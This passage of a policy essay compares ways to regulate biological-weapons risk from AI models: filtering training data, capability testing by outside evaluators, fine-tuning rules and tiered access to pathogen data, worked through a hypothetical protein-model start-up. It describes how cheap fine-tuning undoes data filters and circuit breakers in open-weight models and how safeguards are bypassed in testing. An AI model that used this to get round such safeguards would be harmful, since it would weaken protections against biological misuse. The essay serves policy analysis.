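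Even with a perfect form, a company could still choose not to filter. Customers and journalists might shame it into filtering, but that seems unlikely to work on a developer whose customers want an unfiltered model.

### Testing the finished model

The framework Anthropic published in June 2026 is the most detailed proposal for capability tests. Companies above its size thresholds would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a summary of the results and, at least every six months, a report on the overall level of risk. Filtering would be one optional way to reduce the risk.

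An outside evaluator with no financial interest in the company would then review the work. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, use the company's most capable models, question the company, and publicly state whether the redactions were appropriate and where it disagreed. Khan's objection to OpenAI's redactions is therefore weaker here, though the evaluator still couldn't reveal confidential details. Anthropic also worries that companies would seek out lenient evaluators, and suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign good ones at random.

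The framework would ban intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance, evaluations and required disclosures. Companies would certify every year that they had followed their own safety framework. Fines for failing to test or report would rise with repeated violations and with global revenue. A vague but true statement about filtering "harmful content" might count as illegally misleading if the company knew that readers would wrongly take it to mean weapons content. Anthropic also says that compliance shouldn't give a company immunity from lawsuits, which would remove one source of false assurance.

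It is less definite about what should happen when a model does badly. Its options for legislators include fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company fixes the violation, and in extreme cases limits on access to models already in use. To prevent abuse, the law could require the agency to go to court, or let it act only on listed violations rather than on its own view of the risk. In OpenAI's version, the government's evaluator could recommend changes but couldn't block a release, and the company could release the model if the evaluator missed its deadline. Khan calls this the weak point of the design for catastrophic risks. The design would be weaker still for open-weight models, since a testing law for those models must include the power to stop a release beforehand.

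A testing law also has to define what counts as passing. ARI, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained in summer 2026 that no law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. Anthropic's menu is a partial exception, because it would let an agency act on a finding of significant catastrophic risk. But the complaint fits California well. There, as Kodama and Chen explain, a large developer writes its own safety framework and faces penalties of up to $1 million for each failure to follow it. A company can therefore reduce its risk of penalties by promising less. In August, ARI (2026) proposed that federal standards define a minimum for these frameworks, with independent assurance that companies meet it. Companies would keep some choice of method, but somebody would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

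An essay on the website From the New World argues for regulating models at the end of fine-tuning instead of during pretraining. This "single point of intervention" would cover every kind of content that worries policymakers, from chemical and biological weapons to misinformation and discrimination. Developers could pretrain on any data and then adjust the model's behaviour to meet the rules. The essay calls this approach effective, targeted and cheap.

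Requiring fine-tuning instead of filtering would certainly cost less. No one would have to inspect a corpus, developers could respond to a new rule without retraining from scratch, and scientific research on pretraining would not be disrupted. For a model that stays on the company's servers, fine-tuning might be enough when combined with monitoring. But an attacker can fine-tune an open-weight model again, and even circuit breaking didn't withstand that for long. The essay also lists many subjects, and a regulator who may set rules on both nerve agents and misinformation already has the broad power over content that free-speech critics fear.

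### Controlling the data at its source

Bloomfield and colleagues propose tiered access to pathogen data, which would give most of the work to the scientists and databases that hold the data. They argue that there is less reason to worry about releasing a model openly if attackers can't get the data they would need to fine-tune it. Filtering doesn't provide this protection while the data stays online, because third parties can use it to fine-tune a filtered model, as Axios notes. Pannu responds that legitimate researchers should have access, but that nobody should post such data where downloads are anonymous and untraceable.

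Secure environments with enough computing power to train AI are expensive, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared platform for small laboratories, with usage fees helping to cover its running costs. This is the only one of the five designs with a published plan for paying small developers' compliance costs. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest that research funders such as the National Institutes of Health write the first rules themselves if Congress is slow.

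Controlling data would also extend the American government's practice of regulating suppliers, whereas a filtering mandate would be a new kind of rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), the White House's November 2026 policy on synthetic DNA puts duties on the companies that sell it and their customers, but not necessarily on developers of AI models. The White House's July policy on high-risk research generally does not cover purely computational work.

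The proposal has large limits, though. It leaves out existing data, and Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that it will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules, since open data crosses borders freely.

### Where the remedies collide

Every design leaves something out, so a legislature would want to combine several or patch one with exemptions or a flexible standard. Many of these patches make another problem worse.

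A precise list of what to filter helps developers comply, but it also helps attackers. Showing the details only to vetted developers would reduce that risk but favour established companies. An informal open-source team or a laboratory abroad might never qualify, so some of the developers who are hardest to supervise would have to filter without the details.

Exempting small firms lowers costs but leaves more models uncovered, and the exemption can extend to other firms. Under the EU's Code, a company can skip the security commitment for any model that is less capable than one the public can already download. This makes sense for preventing theft, because a thief gains little by stealing the weaker model. But if a filtering law used the same rule, an exempt start-up could release one capable unfiltered model for download, and every developer of a weaker model would then be exempt too. The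 Code also has a milder option, which lets small and medium-sized companies give less detail in their reports. They stay covered, but the regulator learns less about firms it probably already knew little about.

Flexible wording, such as a duty of "adequate" filtering with the details left to a standard, allows the requirements to keep up with research but makes violations harder to prove. A regulator needs only a measurement to show that a company missed a numerical target. To show that a filter was inadequate, she needs evidence of what a competent developer would have done when training began, and most of the people who could testify about that work for developers.

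The standard-setters can also come to depend on the industry. Khan warns that a body that updates its own standards is always open to influence by the most technically capable party. Public consultation on each binding change offers some protection, but it takes time, and speed was the reason for leaving the details out of the statute. A legislature could instead make the developer prove that its filter was adequate. That would help the regulator but burden small firms, which have fewer people to prepare the evidence.

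Capability tests avoid the need to define hazardous data, but their results depend on elicitation, the effort to draw out everything a model can do. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because the tester wrote a poor prompt, gave up too early or didn't provide a search tool. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (June 2026) recommends reporting how easily people can bypass a model's safeguards and how the model performs once they have, with separate results for each major way the company offers it. The EU's Code already requires companies to compare the risk with safeguards in place against the risk from a "fully elicited" model, and to supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples might expose a test in which the model refused every question, but they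 can't rule out that a more skilful tester would have got more from the model.

Good elicitation also conflicts with the designs that restrict data. To find out what an attacker could do with an open-weight model, evaluators have to fine-tune it on hazardous material, which means building the dangerous version themselves. If the law restricts access to that material, they need special permission to get it. They also need good security, which Anthropic would require of anyone testing a model with reduced safeguards.

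### One biology model under two designs

Suppose a start-up with 30 employees trains a protein-design model with 3 billion parameters and wants to publish the weights. The law would first have to cover the company, but Anthropic's thresholds would exclude it because it is too small and its model took too little computation to train.

The EU's rules would probably exclude it too, judging by ESM3, a real model of the same kind. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, conclude that the AI Act doesn't meaningfully regulate ESM3, though they think it should. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, a general-purpose model must have taken more than 10^23 operations to train and be able to generate language. ESM3 generates proteins, so it doesn't fit that definition. A model that isn't general-purpose can't count as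 a systemic risk, even though the Act names biological weapons as a concern and mentions biological sequences among its criteria. Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law for Now* criticizes the same contradiction.

The free version of ESM3 may not meet the computation criterion either. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with its 1.4 billion parameters on the 771 billion tokens that Qureshi and colleagues report would take fewer than 10^22 operations. They put its training at about 10^24, but that figure probably refers to the largest version.

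Suppose the legislature has written a special rule that covers the start-up and requires fixed removal. The official list includes all proteins from viruses that infect humans. The start-up's engineers quickly delete them using the organism labels in the database. An inspector searches the remaining data, finds a batch of viral proteins with missing labels, and has the company remove those too before training begins. The company can then legally publish the model, and the inspector never has to run it. In the British experiment on protein models, about $80 of fine-tuning restored what a similar filter had removed from a model of the same size.

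Now assume that the law instead requires capability tests and lets the start-up train on any data. Before release, an outside evaluator fine-tunes the model on public viral proteins for a day, as an attacker would, and measures how well it predicts the effects of mutations in human viruses. If the start-up did filter its data, the evaluator finds that the filter does little to stop an attacker with $80 to spend. She still has to decide whether the model is too dangerous to publish, without a benchmark that links its scores to real harm. If she decides that it is, the start-up has already spent its money on training.

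| What has gone wrong | Would fixed removal catch it? | Would capability tests catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The start-up forgot to filter one database | Yes, if the inspector searches the data | Only if the model's scores rise noticeably |
| Cheap fine-tuning restores the missing ability | No | Yes, if the evaluator tries fine-tuning |
| Permitted data taught the model about viruses | No | Yes, if the tests cover those viruses |
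| The model has a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test | Partly, if it depends on listed data | No |

The last row gives the best reason for keeping a removal duty alongside the tests. An evaluator who judges every open-weight model by what it can do after a day of fine-tuning gives the start-up almost no credit for filtering. If the law made filtering optional, the start-up would sensibly skip it and keep the viral data, which its vaccine customers want. Users who would never have fine-tuned the model would then get its full abilities with viruses as soon as they downloaded it.
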